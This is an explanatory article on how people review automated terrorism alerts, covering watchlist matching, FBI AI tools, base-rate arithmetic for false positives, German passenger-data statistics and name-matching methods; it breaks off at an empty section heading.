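# Human Review of Automated Terrorism Alerts

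## What an automated terrorism alert is and who checks it

An automated terrorism alert is a notice from software that a person, message or event may be connected with terrorism. The software produces alerts for border agencies, police forces and intelligence services by comparing travellers' details, fingerprints, faces, communications or tips from the public with lists of suspects or patterns considered suspicious. A reviewer, such as an analyst, police officer or fingerprint examiner, then decides whether to dismiss the alert, look for more information or pass it to someone who can act. Many of these systems also look for other serious criminals, so figures about them do not always concern terrorism alone.

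### The path of an alert

On April 17, 2022, the US Border Patrol apprehended a migrant and 14 family members in Yuma, Arizona. Record checks turned up a possible match between the migrant and the terrorist watchlist, the US government's list of known and suspected terrorists. The Threat Screening Center, the FBI office that manages the list, could not tell whether the migrant was the person on it. Its staff classed the match as inconclusive and sent a request for an interview with the migrant to the National Targeting Center, a unit of Customs and Border Protection that vets travellers.

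The interview request then went to the wrong email address, according to HSToday, which reported the findings of the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general. The targeting centre also asked the Yuma processing centre for help, but staff there were struggling with a rise in arrivals and did not answer. Customs and Border Protection obtained information that the screening centre wanted but never passed it on, and the migrant was free two days after being apprehended.

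On April 21 the family checked in at Palm Springs, California, for a flight to Tampa. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which checks passengers on domestic flights against the watchlist, gave the screening centre further details, and this time the centre confirmed the match. Immigration officers set out to arrest the migrant, but they waited eight days for a paper file and had trouble getting the migrant's GPS data. They made the arrest on May 6.

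Other alerts follow much the same stages. Data arrive from a border post, an airline or a telephone call, and software compares them with a list or a pattern. A possible match joins a queue. A reviewer dismisses it, asks for more information or forwards it, and an officer or investigator acts on the decision. In the Yuma case the comparison worked, but the process broke down when reviewers asked for more information, and the release went ahead while the alert was still open.

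A traffic stop can set off the same sequence. *Terrorist Watchlist* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes the steps. A police officer or dispatcher enters the driver's details in the National Crime Information Center, an FBI database that police also use to find fugitives and stolen property. If the details resemble those of someone on the watchlist, the officer gets a message with instructions to phone the Threat Screening Center and not to tell the driver about the list. An analyst at the centre takes the call and tries to confirm or rule out the match. The analyst may ask for more details, such as a description of the car, and can search other databases.

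A police officer reviews this alert first, with less information than the screening centre, which reviews it second. The officer may decide at the roadside that the driver is someone else and never call the centre. Officials there accept this because calls about every possible match would overload their staff, but they do not know how often officers dismiss alerts they should have reported. In 12 of GAO's 26 interviews with police and other bodies, officials said their officers did not always call when the alert warranted it. In six, officials said other material on the screen could obscure the watchlist message. GAO chose the four states for these interviews partly because they reported many encounters, so the counts cannot be generalised to American police as a whole.

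The result of a review may never get back to the people who handled the alert. The screening centre once had a unit that sampled alerts, looked for the matching phone calls and contacted police forces whose officers had not phoned. The unit closed around 2020, partly for lack of resources, and officials told GAO they knew of no one on staff who could explain how it had worked.

Some software learns from earlier reviews. In an inventory of its AI systems, the Department of Justice listed a program trained on data from people who had reviewed complaints in the Threat Intake Processing System, which the FBI uses for tips from the public. If those reviewers wrongly dismissed a certain kind of complaint, the program is likely to do the same.

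### Five kinds of alert

The reviewer's task depends on what the software compared. For a name match, it compared a name and other details, such as a date of birth, with a list. A search for exact matches would miss too many people. The FBI's *TSC Data Search Software Requirement* (2024), a notice to software companies, explains that one person may have several versions of a name because of nicknames, aliases, long and short forms, or changes over a lifetime. Matching software therefore also returns near matches. A looser search finds more of these variants, but it also returns more unrelated people with similar names.

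A biometric match compares fingerprints, faces or irises. The software reduces each image to a set of measurements and scores how closely two sets agree. The reviewer then judges whether the images come from the same person, which takes a different skill from comparing birth dates. *AI tools central to FBI counterterrorism efforts, US privacy board says* (Swift and Dinzeo, 2025) reports that the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, found that facial recognition from the company Clearview AI has become a key tool for the FBI.

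An alert can also concern someone who is on no list. A pattern rule triggers an alert about anyone with a certain set of characteristics, perhaps a route combined with a way of paying for the ticket. People may write the rule, or software may derive it from past data. Other programs look for connections, such as a telephone number that a passenger shares with a suspect. The Intercept (2018) described a contract for the company DataRobot to build models for the Department of Homeland Security that would identify high-risk passengers in less than a second. The department assumed that the software would produce false positives and required its accuracy to improve when it met them. This improvement depends on somebody finding out and recording which alerts were mistaken.

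A ranked tip starts when a person reports a threat. Software then estimates how urgent the report is and moves it up or down the queue. The Washington Examiner's *Kash Patel says he uses AI everywhere at the FBI* quotes the FBI director as writing that every tip to the bureau now receives a "lead value". In CBS News' *FBI using AI to zero in on threats faster, deputy director says*, Deputy Director Christopher Raia describes AI as a way to identify threats and act on them faster. A tip with a low score is not dismissed, but it may have to wait.

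The last kind of alert is an assessment written by AI. The FBI's tools for tips also transcribe calls and draft summaries of the threat, so a reviewer may read the summary before hearing the caller, or never hear the caller at all. The summary mixes what the caller said with the software's choice of words and emphasis. The reviewer can check it only by listening to the recording, whereas a name match already provides two records to compare.

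These kinds often overlap. A pattern rule may flag a booking, a name search may then link the passenger to a watchlist record, and a fingerprint may settle whether the record is the passenger's.

### Wrong data, the wrong person and the meaningless match

Bad alerts, often called glitches, have several causes. Sometimes the data are wrong, for example because a clerk mistyped a birth date or a record stayed on the list after the suspicion behind it proved unfounded. Audits of the screening centre's database have repeatedly found errors in the data behind its alerts, according to *Minority Report*, an article in the libertarian magazine Reason. In other cases the record is accurate but describes somebody else, such as a suspect who shares the traveller's name and year of birth. An accurate match can also be irrelevant to terrorism. For example, software might link a passenger with a suspect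 because both have called the same taxi firm.

Each fault needs its own check. Fingerprints can clear a traveller who merely shares a suspect's name, but when a traveller's own record is wrong, fingerprints will only confirm that the record belongs to that person. The reviewer then has to ask the agency that supplied the information whether it is still correct. Neither check would reveal the problem with the taxi number, because the record and the identity are both correct. In that case the reviewer has to consider what else could explain the link and look for evidence that does not depend on it.

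A false positive is an alert about someone or something the system was not looking for. The traveller with a suspect's name is a clear example. The taxi passenger is harder to classify, because the alert is correct if the program was meant to find everyone who called a suspect's contacts, but a false positive if it was meant to find terrorists. Two agencies could therefore report very different error rates for the same set of alerts.

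A false negative is a real threat that the software did not flag or that a reviewer dismissed. False negatives are much harder to count than false positives because a wrongly dismissed alert looks like any other closed case in the files. A lead is an alert that justifies further inquiry after review, but it is not a finding of guilt.

Confirming a match establishes only that the person at the checkpoint is the person in the record, not that the person is a threat. GAO explains that an agency can generally put someone on the US watchlist on reasonable suspicion, which requires specific information but falls well short of proof. Official practice allows for this by generally letting passengers who match the watchlist board after a more thorough search, unless they are on the No Fly list, a narrower list of people whom airlines may not carry. GAO cites improperly arresting a person on the watchlist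 as an example of police overreaction, and failing to report the encounter as an example of underreaction.

The same caution applies to statistics. Between fiscal years 2019 and 2024, 2,198 state, local and tribal law enforcement agencies reported encounters that the screening centre confirmed as matches. Those confirmations establish who the people were, but not how many of them were dangerous. For the same reason, the Yuma match alone does not show whether the migrant who was released was a real threat.

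### From separate lists to shared screening

Before the September 11, 2001, attacks, US agencies kept separate lists of suspects, so one agency could miss a person another suspected. In 2003 President George W. Bush ordered the government to combine the lists. The FBI became responsible for a single watchlist, which now has nearly two million names according to Reason, and for a centre that answers queries about it day and night.

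The government abandoned a planned passenger-screening system called CAPPS II in 2004 after failing to allay concerns about it, and replaced it with Secure Flight. The National Academies' *Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists* (2008) describes how the two differ. Under Secure Flight, the TSA compares passengers with the terrorist lists itself instead of using a contractor. The new program also limited its checks to terrorism and ruled out commercial data.

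The European Union adopted its own system in 2016. Its directive requires airlines to send passenger name records, the booking data they hold on each traveller, to national units that screen them for terrorism and other serious crime. The units may check the records against databases and pattern rules, so European reviewers handle alerts both about people on a list and about people whom no agency had suspected before. The directive requires a person to review each match individually before the authorities act on it.

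### The FBI's 2026 request for predictive tools

In the FBI's *Threat Screening Center AI Enhancement* (2026), a notice of March 27, the bureau asked companies to describe AI tools that could help the screening centre, and gave them until April 10 to reply. This was a request for information, a step at which an agency gathers ideas and prices without offering a contract. The bureau wanted to automate repetitive manual work on large volumes of data, including the work of filling gaps in its information by querying outside systems. The FBI (2026) asked about six tools:

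- a knowledge base of the centre's procedures and directives
- a search across separate databases, with summaries that name their sources
- automatic reports that start from an identifier and keep their citations
- questions in ordinary language, with answers that combine several datasets
- predictive models whose data users can trace to their origin
- charts, dashboards and maps

The databases would stay separate, and the tools would search across them. The citation requirement matters because reviewers can check a summary only if they can find its sources.

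Critics objected to the predictive modelling. When new data arrive, the software is to compare them with existing records and "predict where additional relevant information may be derived across federated systems". Read literally, this describes a tool that guesses where more information may be found, and the bureau's public notice supports that reading because it emphasises filling gaps. Reason concluded instead that the centre wants help predicting who might be a terrorist, and called this pre-crime policing. Coin Center's *The FBI wants to use predictive AI for its watchlist*, a newsletter article from a cryptocurrency policy group, quotes the same passage, and its author admits not knowing exactly what it means.

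Reason's case rests largely on the politics around the FBI's request. The request mentions an NSPM-7, but two memoranda have that number. One, from 2017, is about sharing information between agencies. The other, a 2025 presidential memorandum on domestic terrorism, directs attention to themes such as anti-capitalism and anti-Christianity. Coin Center thinks the request refers to the 2017 memorandum. Reason agrees that it probably does, but says the Threat Screening Center also helps to carry out the 2025 one. Reason also says the second Trump administration changed the centre's name from "Terrorist" to "Threat" Screening Center. That seems wrong, because the new name already appears in the FBI's *Threat Screening Center Information Technology Development, Operations & Maintenance, Service Desk* (2021), a notice to contractors from the first months of the Biden administration.

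Coin Center's own worry is narrower. The request does not mention political beliefs, and the FBI says that no one can go on the watchlist solely for beliefs or activities that the First Amendment protects. But "solely" still allows beliefs to count alongside other factors. A model that looks for similarities to existing records can also pick up anything in those records, including a person's politics if an agent wrote them down. The published wording does not rule this out, although it does not show that the FBI intends it.

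Outsiders may find it hard to tell whether the FBI later builds such a model. In August 2026 the FBI's chief AI officer, Katie Noyes, said that the bureau had 139 approved uses of AI, according to FedScoop's *FBI is using much more AI than what it previously disclosed* (2026). The bureau's public inventory from January listed 50, and Noyes did not say what the new ones were for.

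## Why most alerts about rare threats are false

A screening program can classify nearly every traveller correctly and still be wrong in nearly all of its alerts. This happens when the people it is meant to detect are much rarer than its mistakes. A reviewer therefore needs to know how common such people are among those screened, as well as how accurate the software is.

### How to calculate the share of correct alerts

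Precision is the share of alerts that are correct, and it depends on three quantities. The base rate, b, is the share of people screened who are real cases. Sensitivity, s, is the share of real cases that the software flags. The false positive rate, f, is the share of innocent people that it flags.

Suppose the software screens N people. Of these, N·b are real cases, and the software flags s·N·b of them. The other N·(1 − b) people are innocent, and it flags f·N·(1 − b) of them. Dividing the correct alerts by all the alerts gives the precision. N appears in every term, so it cancels out:

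precision = s·b / (s·b + f·(1 − b))

If a population of 100 million includes 100 people the authorities are looking for, the base rate is one in a million. Software with a sensitivity of 99% and a false positive rate of 0.1% would correctly flag 99 of the 100. It would also flag about 100,000 of the 99,999,900 innocent people. Precision would be 99 divided by 100,099, so only about one alert in a thousand would be correct.

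*An Explainer on the Base Rate Fallacy and PNR*, by the Austrian digital rights group epicenter.works, gives the example of a city of one million people, 100 of whom are terrorists. A system that errs 1% of the time in each direction would flag 99 terrorists and 9,999 other people, so fewer than 1% of its alerts would be correct. Many people would guess that an alert from such a system is 99% likely to be right. They concentrate on the evidence about the individual and ignore how rare terrorists are, a mistake psychologists call the base rate fallacy.

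Better sensitivity hardly changes the result. In the population of 100 million, raising it from 99% to 100% adds one correct alert and leaves the 100,000 false ones. The false positive rate matters far more, but it would have to fall from one in a thousand to about one in a million before half the alerts were correct. A buyer learns even less from a single figure for "accuracy". A program that never flagged anyone would be right about 99.9999% of this population but find none of the people sought.

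The same problem affects the passenger name records that European airlines send to the authorities. In *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance*, Wernick, Söderholm and Medlar (2025) estimate that screening with 99.9% accuracy would produce 500,000 false positives a year across the European Union. They point out that removing bias from the software would not solve this. Fairer software might spread its mistakes more evenly across different groups of passengers, but it would still make a great many.

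### What a reviewer can add

Suppose reviewers examine all 100,099 alerts, keeping 90% of the true ones and wrongly passing 1% of the false ones. About 89 true alerts and 1,000 false ones remain. Precision rises from 0.1% to about 8%, which is a large gain, although most of the remaining alerts are still false. However, eleven of the 100 people sought have now escaped notice, one because the software missed them and ten because a reviewer dismissed the alert.

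This calculation assumes that the reviewers' errors are independent of the software's, meaning that reviewers are no more likely to misjudge an innocent person the software has flagged than any other innocent person. Under this assumption, reviewers who would wrongly suspect 1% of innocent people in general would also confirm 1% of the false alerts.

If the reviewers' errors are not independent of the software's, their error rate across the whole population is a poor guide to their error rate on the alerts. Reviewers who wrongly suspected 1% of the population would suspect a million people, and those could include all 100,000 of the software's false alerts. The reviewers would then remove no false alerts but still lose a tenth of the true ones, so precision would be slightly lower than before the review.

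Even a small overlap can roughly halve precision. Suppose one false alert in a hundred concerns somebody with the same name and birth date as a suspect, and the reviewers have no other information. They pass all 1,000 of these alerts, along with 1% of the other 99,000. That leaves 1,990 false alerts instead of 1,000, and precision drops from about 8% to about 4%. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output instead of checking it oneself, would have a similar effect.

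Reviewers therefore help most when they have evidence that the software did not use. A photograph may quickly clear somebody whose name and birth date match a suspect's, but rereading the name and birth date will clear almost nobody. With such evidence, reviewers may do better than the assumption of independence implies.

European law relies heavily on this individual review. Wernick's team criticises the EU's Court of Justice for expecting human review to correct the system without considering how many false alerts the reviewers will receive, and even calls the court's safeguards a legal fiction. That seems too strong as a general verdict, because independent reviewers could remove 99 of every 100 false alerts. But outsiders cannot check whether they do, because the law keeps the system's accuracy secret.

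### What German passenger screening produced

German figures let us compare the arithmetic with a working system. The Bundestag's *Verarbeitung von Fluggastdaten in Deutschland im Jahr 2025* (2026), a government reply to members of parliament from the Left party, describes the work of the passenger information unit at the Federal Criminal Police Office. In 2025 the system processed the data of 176.9 million passengers, counting frequent flyers repeatedly. Comparison with databases produced 242,427 cases, and comparison with pattern rules produced 4,615. The unit reviewed all of them and forwarded 100,406 to the responsible authorities.

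Reviewers thus upheld about 41% of the cases, compared with 0.1% in the worked example, because the base rate was much higher. The German reviewers confirmed about 570 matches per million passengers, while the example has one person sought per million. The software's error rate was probably about the same. If every case that the reviewers dismissed was a false alert, the false positive rate was about 0.08% of passengers, close to the 0.1% in the example.

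Most of those matches were not for people suspected of terrorism. The screening covers terrorism and all other serious crime, and the government publishes no separate figure for terrorism. About three quarters of the forwarded alerts (76,204) came from searches for objects, such as documents. The government has not evaluated their outcomes.

For searches that concerned people, the figures go one step further. Officers found the passenger and established that this was the person sought in 12,819 cases. The notices behind these cases asked for quite different things:

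- 5,408 called for a targeted open check
- 2,848 were meant to establish where the person was living or staying
- 2,549 called for police observation or a covert check
- 1,556 were for an arrest
- 458 were for a refusal of entry

The government counted 982 arrests on entry in 2025, compared with 1,556 arrest notices. The gap may be because it does not count such arrests for flights within the EU. In 2024, 616 of the 1,525 arrests involved EU flights.

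The precision depends heavily on what counts as a correct alert. It is about 41% if every forwarded case counts, about 5% if officers must have found the right person, and 0.6% if only the arrest notices count. The precision for terrorism is unknown. The lower figures may also understate the software's precision because, as the members of parliament noted, some passengers book a flight and never take it. Officers waiting at the gate will not find such a passenger, even if the match was correct.

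The figures from earlier years need similar care:

| Year | Unit counted | From databases | From patterns | Forwarded after review | Forwarded object searches |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2022 | Hits | 441,608 | — | 87,845 | — |
| 2023 | Hits | 377,363 | 6,415 | 68,856 | 53,773 |
| 2024 | Cases | 207,409 | 6,831 | 89,982 | 67,059 |
| 2025 | Cases | 242,427 | 4,615 | 100,406 | 76,204 |

The 2022 figures come from the questioners' introduction to the Bundestag's *Aktueller Stand der Fluggastdatenspeicherung in Deutschland und in der Europäischen Union*, a June 2024 government reply that also gives the 2023 figures. The 2024 row comes from the Bundestag's *Sachstand und Gesetzgebungsvorhaben zur Fluggastdatenspeicherung in Deutschland* (2025).

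Reviewers forwarded about 20% of the alerts in 2022 and about 42% in 2024, but the government changed what it counted between those years. One passenger on one flight can produce several hits, which the 2024 figures group into a single case. The forwarded total for 2023 already counted cases. If the 2022 total did too, an average of two hits per case would be enough to explain the whole increase, even if the software had not become more precise. The change is easy to miss. When the Left party's members asked about 2025, they again described the 207,409 cases of 2024 as hits.

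The denominator can also mislead. In their introduction, the questioners calculated that the people found on arrival in 2022 made up 0.005% of all passengers. They divided 19,827 people by 424.3 million data records, but airlines often send several records for the same passenger. In 2023 there were about 3.6 records per passenger. If the ratio was similar in 2022, the true share would have been nearly four times as high, though still tiny.

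Early Austrian figures look much worse than the German ones. Between February and mid-May 2019, according to epicenter.works, the Austrian unit received 7.6 million records, which produced about 490 hits a day. It reported 51 confirmed matches, and airport staff intervened in 30 cases. If the daily average held, roughly one hit in a thousand led to a confirmed match. The group argues that thousands of innocent passengers may face police investigations or lose the right to enter a country as a result. Reviewers seem to have dismissed nearly all the hits before anyone at an airport acted, but the figures don't show what happened to the travellers' data in the meantime.

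We can't tell from this how well software can predict who is dangerous. About 98% of the German cases in 2025 came from databases, where the authorities already had a reason to look for the person or object. The government did not say how many of the 4,615 pattern cases its reviewers upheld. The patterns were also not all about terrorism, since 27 of the 83 in use in October 2025 came from the customs service.

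### The case against predicting terrorism

Besides pointing to the base rate, critics of prediction doubt that anyone can build software with a low false positive rate for terrorism, because there are too few attacks for it to learn from.

Jeff Jonas, an engineer at IBM, and Jim Harper of the libertarian Cato Institute set out this argument in *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining* (2006), after the US government had begun to explore data mining, the search for unknown patterns in large collections of data. They explain that companies that look for credit card fraud can train their models on many thousands of known cases a year. Major terrorist attacks happen only once or twice every few years, and each is planned and carried out differently. Software cannot learn a reliable pattern from so few and such varied examples.

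Jonas and Harper also reject searching for anybody whose behaviour is unusual, because everyone is unusual in some respect and a terrorist can take care to act normally. They recommend what they call subject-based analysis, which starts with known suspects and follows their connections, whereas pattern-based analysis starts without a suspect. The hijackers of September 11, 2001, shared addresses, telephone numbers and even a frequent flyer number, and the government already suspected two of them.

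Their main example of a failed prediction is a search that Hank Asher, the owner of the data company Seisint, ran shortly after the attacks. He searched the company's records for people with characteristics that might suggest ties to terrorism, including ethnicity and religion. His list of 1,200 people included five of the hijackers. Jonas and Harper describe this as a false positive rate of more than 99%, by which they mean the share of names on the list that were wrong (a matter of precision), not the share of innocent people who were flagged.

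The example is less one-sided than they suggest. In a population of 300 million, 1,200 names chosen at random would almost certainly have included none of the 19 hijackers. The list included five, about 66,000 times the rate in the population, though it missed the other 14. If investigators had received such a list before the attacks, they could have worked through it. But Asher drew it up afterwards, when the attackers' identities and methods were known, so it shows little about what the program would have found beforehand.

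A National Academies committee reached a similar but more qualified conclusion in 2008. It judged automated identification of terrorists "neither feasible as an objective nor desirable as a goal" of technology development. It noted that companies can usually check a prediction, for instance by phoning a customer about a suspicious payment, and then improve their models. Agencies rarely get such feedback on terrorism because they seldom know who in a database is a terrorist.

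The committee still thought analysts could usefully search for patterns they already had reason to associate with an attack, either from past plots or from working out what an attack on a particular target would require. The results could help analysts decide where to investigate further, but should never be the only basis for an arrest, a search or a denial of rights.

Munk (2017), in *100,000 false positives for every real terrorist*, reviewed the literature and concluded that prediction is ineffective and risky, with potentially 100,000 false positives for each terrorist found. The worked example above produces about 1,000. To reach Munk's figure with the rest of the example unchanged, the software would have to flag almost 10% of innocent people instead of 0.1%, or only one person in 100 million would have to be a terrorist. Both are possible, but the figure depends on such assumptions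 and should not be read as the measured performance of a working system.

### What defenders of data mining reply

Kim Taipale, who directed a research centre on technology and security policy, answered Jonas and Harper in January 2007 in written testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee, *The Privacy Implications of Government Data Mining Programs* (Taipale, 2007). Taipale accepted that a single test for a very rare event will produce mostly false positives. In Taipale's example, a test that is 99.9% accurate screens a population of 300 million that includes 3,000 terrorists. It finds 2,997 terrorists and flags 299,997 innocent people.

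Taipale objected that no sensible agency would stop there. A real system would apply several tests in turn, each examining only the people the previous one had flagged. A further test with the same accuracy and fully independent errors would leave about 2,994 terrorists and 300 innocent people, raising precision from 1% to 91%. But a later test that relied on the same data and made the same mistakes would flag the same innocent people again, so each stage needs new evidence.

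In testimony, Taipale cited research on model systems in which several stages greatly reduced false positives with almost no false negatives. In these systems, links from confirmed cases also helped recover people an earlier stage had missed. Taipale acknowledged that real systems needed more research. Links can only recover missed suspects connected to someone the system has already found, so they are little help in finding a person acting alone.

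Because there are too few attacks to learn from, Taipale proposed looking for the activities that precede them, such as identity theft, money transfers and weapons purchases, which are common enough to supply training data. But they are also common among people with no interest in terrorism, so even a model that detected identity theft perfectly would mostly find ordinary thieves. Its results could narrow a search, but somebody would still have to work out which of the thieves might be involved in terrorism.

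The two sides also disagree about what happens when terrorists adapt. Jonas and Harper think adaptation makes the software useless. Taipale argues that avoiding detection takes effort, creates chances for mistakes and can itself be visible. British forces in Northern Ireland, for example, watched the side roads near a roadblock to see who turned off. The National Academies likewise thought that forcing terrorists to abandon proven methods would put them at a disadvantage. But evasion can be spotted only if someone is watching for it, and a pattern rule written for the old behaviour will not detect the new behaviour.

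A broader reply is that every method produces errors. *NRC Report*, a 2008 post on The Noisy Channel about news of the National Academies' study, pointed out that low-tech methods have false positives too. The useful comparison is between data mining and whatever investigators would do without it, but this is difficult to make from outside. When the committee's chairman asked whether data mining had prevented attacks, Harper (2007), in *The Privacy Implications of Government Data Mining Programs*, replied that secrecy made it hard to know which programs used it, let alone whether they worked.

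Some of the disagreement is about definitions. Matching a traveller against a list is not prediction, because the authorities have already decided whom they want to find. List matching has its own false positives, but the shortage of past attacks does not affect it. The critics accept list matching, which produces most of the German alerts. Jonas and Harper also accept following a suspect's contacts. Taipale thinks they draw too sharp a line between subject-based and pattern-based searches, because a program can search for a general pattern, such as shared frequent flyer accounts, and then keep only the accounts linked to a suspect.

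The case is harder when there is no suspect to start from. Chatham House (2019), a British policy institute, described how AI can supplement traditional investigation by analysing a broad section of the population to find previously unknown threats. This use has the lowest base rate, and the critics' argument is strongest against it.

### Narrower groups and cheap filters

Jonas and Harper say that false positives will make the results nearly useless "unless investigators can winnow their investigations down" to data already known to contain many real cases. Taipale quotes an earlier blog post in which Jonas was more positive, calling data mining "quite useful" for deciding which of the many people with expired US visas to examine first.

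The effect of a narrower group is easy to calculate. The following table keeps the sensitivity of 99% and the false positive rate of 0.1%, and assumes that all 100 people sought are still in the group:

| People screened | True alerts | False alerts | Precision |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 million | 99 | 100,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 million | 99 | 1,000 | 9% |
| 100,000 | 99 | 100 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 99 | 10 | 91% |

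In practice, some of the people sought will fall outside the group. If the group of 100,000 contained only 30 of them, precision would be about 23%, and the software would never examine the other 70. The false positive rate is also likely to rise, because people who have travelled to the same conflict zone as a suspect, for instance, resemble the suspect more than the average passenger does and are harder for software to tell apart from the suspect. Narrowing helps when it is based on good intelligence. A group chosen at random would have the same base rate as the whole population.

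Low precision is more tolerable when following up on each alert takes little effort and does little harm. In a medical comparison, Jonas and Harper imagine a disease that affects one person in a thousand and a test that is right 99% of the time. Testing 300 million people would detect 297,000 cases and send nearly three million healthy people for a biopsy. Few doctors would accept that, but more might if the next step were a cheap and harmless blood test.

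The same is true of alerts. At one minute each, one reviewer could clear the 100,000 false alerts in the first example in about 1,700 hours, roughly a year's work. Germany's unit, with about 100 posts, reviewed well over 200,000 cases in 2025. Fully investigating each alert for a week would take more than 2,000 years of work. A first filter can therefore make many mistakes as long as the next check is quick and nothing happens to the traveller before it.

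More checks would improve precision, but each one would also miss some of the people sought. In the worked example, the reviewers reduce the alerts to 89 true and 1,000 false. A further independent review with the same error rates would leave about 80 true and 10 false, so almost nine in ten of the remaining alerts would be correct. However, 20 of the 100 people sought would have been missed, nearly all because a reviewer dismissed a correct alert.

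False alerts take up staff time, and the traveller may also face extra questions, a missed flight or a lasting record. The public may accept more of this than the critics assume. In a survey of 1,550 adults in Finland, Wernick and colleagues estimated that respondents considered a false positive rate of up to 14.7% legitimate for air travel. At that rate, Germany's passengers in 2025 would have triggered about 26 million false alerts, over a hundred times the number of cases the system actually produced. The researchers suggest that Finns' high trust in the authorities may explain the result, but they also question how well people can account for harm to others.

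## Checking whether a traveller is the person on the watchlist

When a traveller's details resemble a watchlist entry, someone has to work out whether both refer to the same person. This question is narrower than whether the traveller is dangerous, and it usually has a definite answer. Reviewers still get it wrong, partly because the spelling of names changes as they pass between alphabets, forms and databases, and partly because many records contain too little information to confirm or rule out a match.

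### How software compares names

Matching software usually starts by removing differences that carry little information. It capitalises every letter, drops accents and hyphens, and may ignore the order of the names, since some countries put the family name first. After this step, "Abd al-Rahman" and "Abdulrahman" look much more alike.

Transliteration, the conversion of a name from one alphabet to another, causes larger differences. Written Arabic normally leaves out short vowels, so whoever puts a name into Latin letters has to supply them. The same name becomes Mohammed, Muhammad or Mohamed. The Latin spelling of a Russian name depends on the language of the person converting it, so Алексей Юдин could be Aleksei Yudin in an American file and Alexej Judin in a German passport.

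A common way to measure the gap between two spellings is edit distance, the smallest number of single-letter insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. Mohammed becomes Muhammad with two substitutions. Two changes matter more in a short name than in a long one, so a program may convert the distance into a score:

similarity = 1 − (edit distance / letters in the longer name)

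The similarity formula does not distinguish variant spellings of a name from different names. Mohammed and Muhammad, which are spellings of the same name, differ in two of their eight letters and score 75%. Hassan and Hussain are different names, but they are also two changes apart and score 71%.

The agency then chooses a threshold, the score at which the software produces an alert. Suppose the list contains Aleksei Yudin. Alexej Judin is four changes away and scores 67%, while Aleksei Yulin, who has a different surname, is one change away and scores 92%. A threshold of 80% would flag Yulin and miss Judin. Lowering it to 65% would flag Judin, but the software would still flag Yulin and would also flag everyone else whose name scores between 65% and 80%.

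Using knowledge of languages in the matching helps more than lowering the threshold. A table of equivalent spellings can treat Aleksei and Alexej as the same name, and a phonetic code can group letters that sound alike, so that a German J matches an English Y. This raises Judin's score without letting in every other weak match. But matching J with Y will also cause false matches among English names, because the two letters sound different in English.

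A date of birth can remove most of the remaining namesakes. Suppose 5,000 travellers share a suspect's name and their birth dates are spread evenly over 60 years. A search by name alone flags all 5,000. Requiring a birth year within one year of the suspect's reduces that to about 250, and requiring the exact date probably leaves no innocent namesakes. But the exact rule also misses the suspect if a clerk mistyped the date or an informant could only guess the suspect's age. A match on January 1 is also less distinctive, because where births often go unregistered, officials may enter that date for anyone who does not know the real one.

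### An example with two similar names

Suppose that a search with a low threshold and a tolerant date rule links a passenger, Alexej Judin, to the record of Aleksei Yudin. The reviewer might see the following details:

| Detail | Watchlist record | Passenger | What the comparison suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Aleksei Yudin | Alexej Judin | Could be the same Russian name in English and German spelling |
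| Date of birth | December 4, 1985 | April 12, 1985 | Could be the same date with day and month swapped |
| Place of birth | Omsk | Omsk | Fits, but more than a million people live there |
| Passport | Russian, issued in 2009 | German, issued in 2021 | Settles nothing, because people change nationality |
| Height | 190 cm | 165 cm | Almost certainly two different people |

The dates may match despite looking different, because an American writes December 4 as 12/4, which most Europeans read as April 12. Everything except the height is consistent with a single man who emigrated to Germany. The height points to two different men, because adults do not shrink by 25 centimetres. A careful reviewer would still ask where the height in the record came from, since an informant's estimate from a photograph would be weaker evidence than a measurement.

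Some details are also better for confirming a match, and others for ruling one out. A shared passport number is strong evidence that two records describe the same person, but different numbers are only weak evidence against a match, since people renew their passports. A large difference in height rules a match out, while an equal height barely supports one, because millions of men are equally tall. If the record gave no height, the reviewer would need a photograph or fingerprints, and without those might have to leave the match unresolved.

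### How the screening centre confirms a match

In the United States, the FBI's Threat Screening Center makes the final decision on identity. It was called the Terrorist Screening Center until March 2025, according to GAO, which is consistent with Reason's account of when the name changed. The FBI's 2021 notice to contractors uses the new name, possibly because it was updated later.

American agencies call it an "encounter" when screening produces a potential match. An encounter can happen without a face-to-face meeting, through an online application for permission to travel or a paper visa petition. The officer or agency that receives the alert contacts the centre, where an analyst compares the person's details with the watchlist record. The record may include photographs, fingerprints and iris scans as well as names and birth dates. The analyst then confirms the match, rejects it or, as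 in the Yuma case, classes it as inconclusive.

This check works only if the watchlist record is detailed enough. An agency that nominates someone as a suspected terrorist must therefore give the centre's analysts enough identifying information to recognise the person later. A nomination that contains only a common name should not be accepted.

Once a match is confirmed, the agency that met the traveller decides what to do under its own rules, and the decision depends largely on which part of the watchlist the record is in. GAO describes several parts besides the No Fly list. People on the Selectee and Expanded Selectee lists undergo extra screening at the airport and may have an air marshal on their flight. The "watchlist exceptions" are people who do not meet the reasonable suspicion standard but have some connection with a person who does.

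The agencies try not to repeat a mistaken match. When the screening centre tells Customs and Border Protection that it has misidentified a traveller, the border agency creates an override record so that its officers do not refer the person for a second inspection next time. The TSA keeps a Cleared List for the same purpose and adds people to it when their complaints to the government's redress program show that they were misidentified.

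State and local police follow a looser procedure, because the message on their screens advises them to call the centre but does not require it. In 12 of GAO's 26 interviews with police officials, the officials said their officers did not consistently call when they should. In nine others, officials believed that their officers did call. Officials in two did not know, and the subject did not come up in the other three. These answers are officials' impressions of their own forces, not a count of missed calls. The Washington Times (2026) reported the result as 12 of 21 police officials, but the figures count interviews, many of which included several officials, and the 21 leaves out the five interviews that gave no answer.

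The officials GAO interviewed blamed the missed calls on cluttered screens, officers' unfamiliarity with the watchlist and the pressure of other tasks. In half of the interviews, officials doubted that all their officers were ready to deal with someone who might be on the watchlist.

The centre had produced a short video and a one-page guide to the handling codes in the alerts, which tell officers what to do, and both were on an FBI website for police. But in 24 of the 26 interviews, officials had either never received reference material from the centre or did not know of any that was current. In 11 interviews, officials said a brief video or a one-page guide would be ideal. The centre held 43 outreach events between fiscal years 2019 and 2024, but only four were for state or local police agencies. GAO recommended that the FBI find out how consistently police report encounters, and the FBI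 agreed.

Police failures to report matches probably affect a small part of the system. About 5% of the confirmed encounters in those six years came from state, local and tribal agencies, and the rest came from federal ones. The police share would be somewhat higher if officers had reported every match.

### The size of the list and the share of wrong matches

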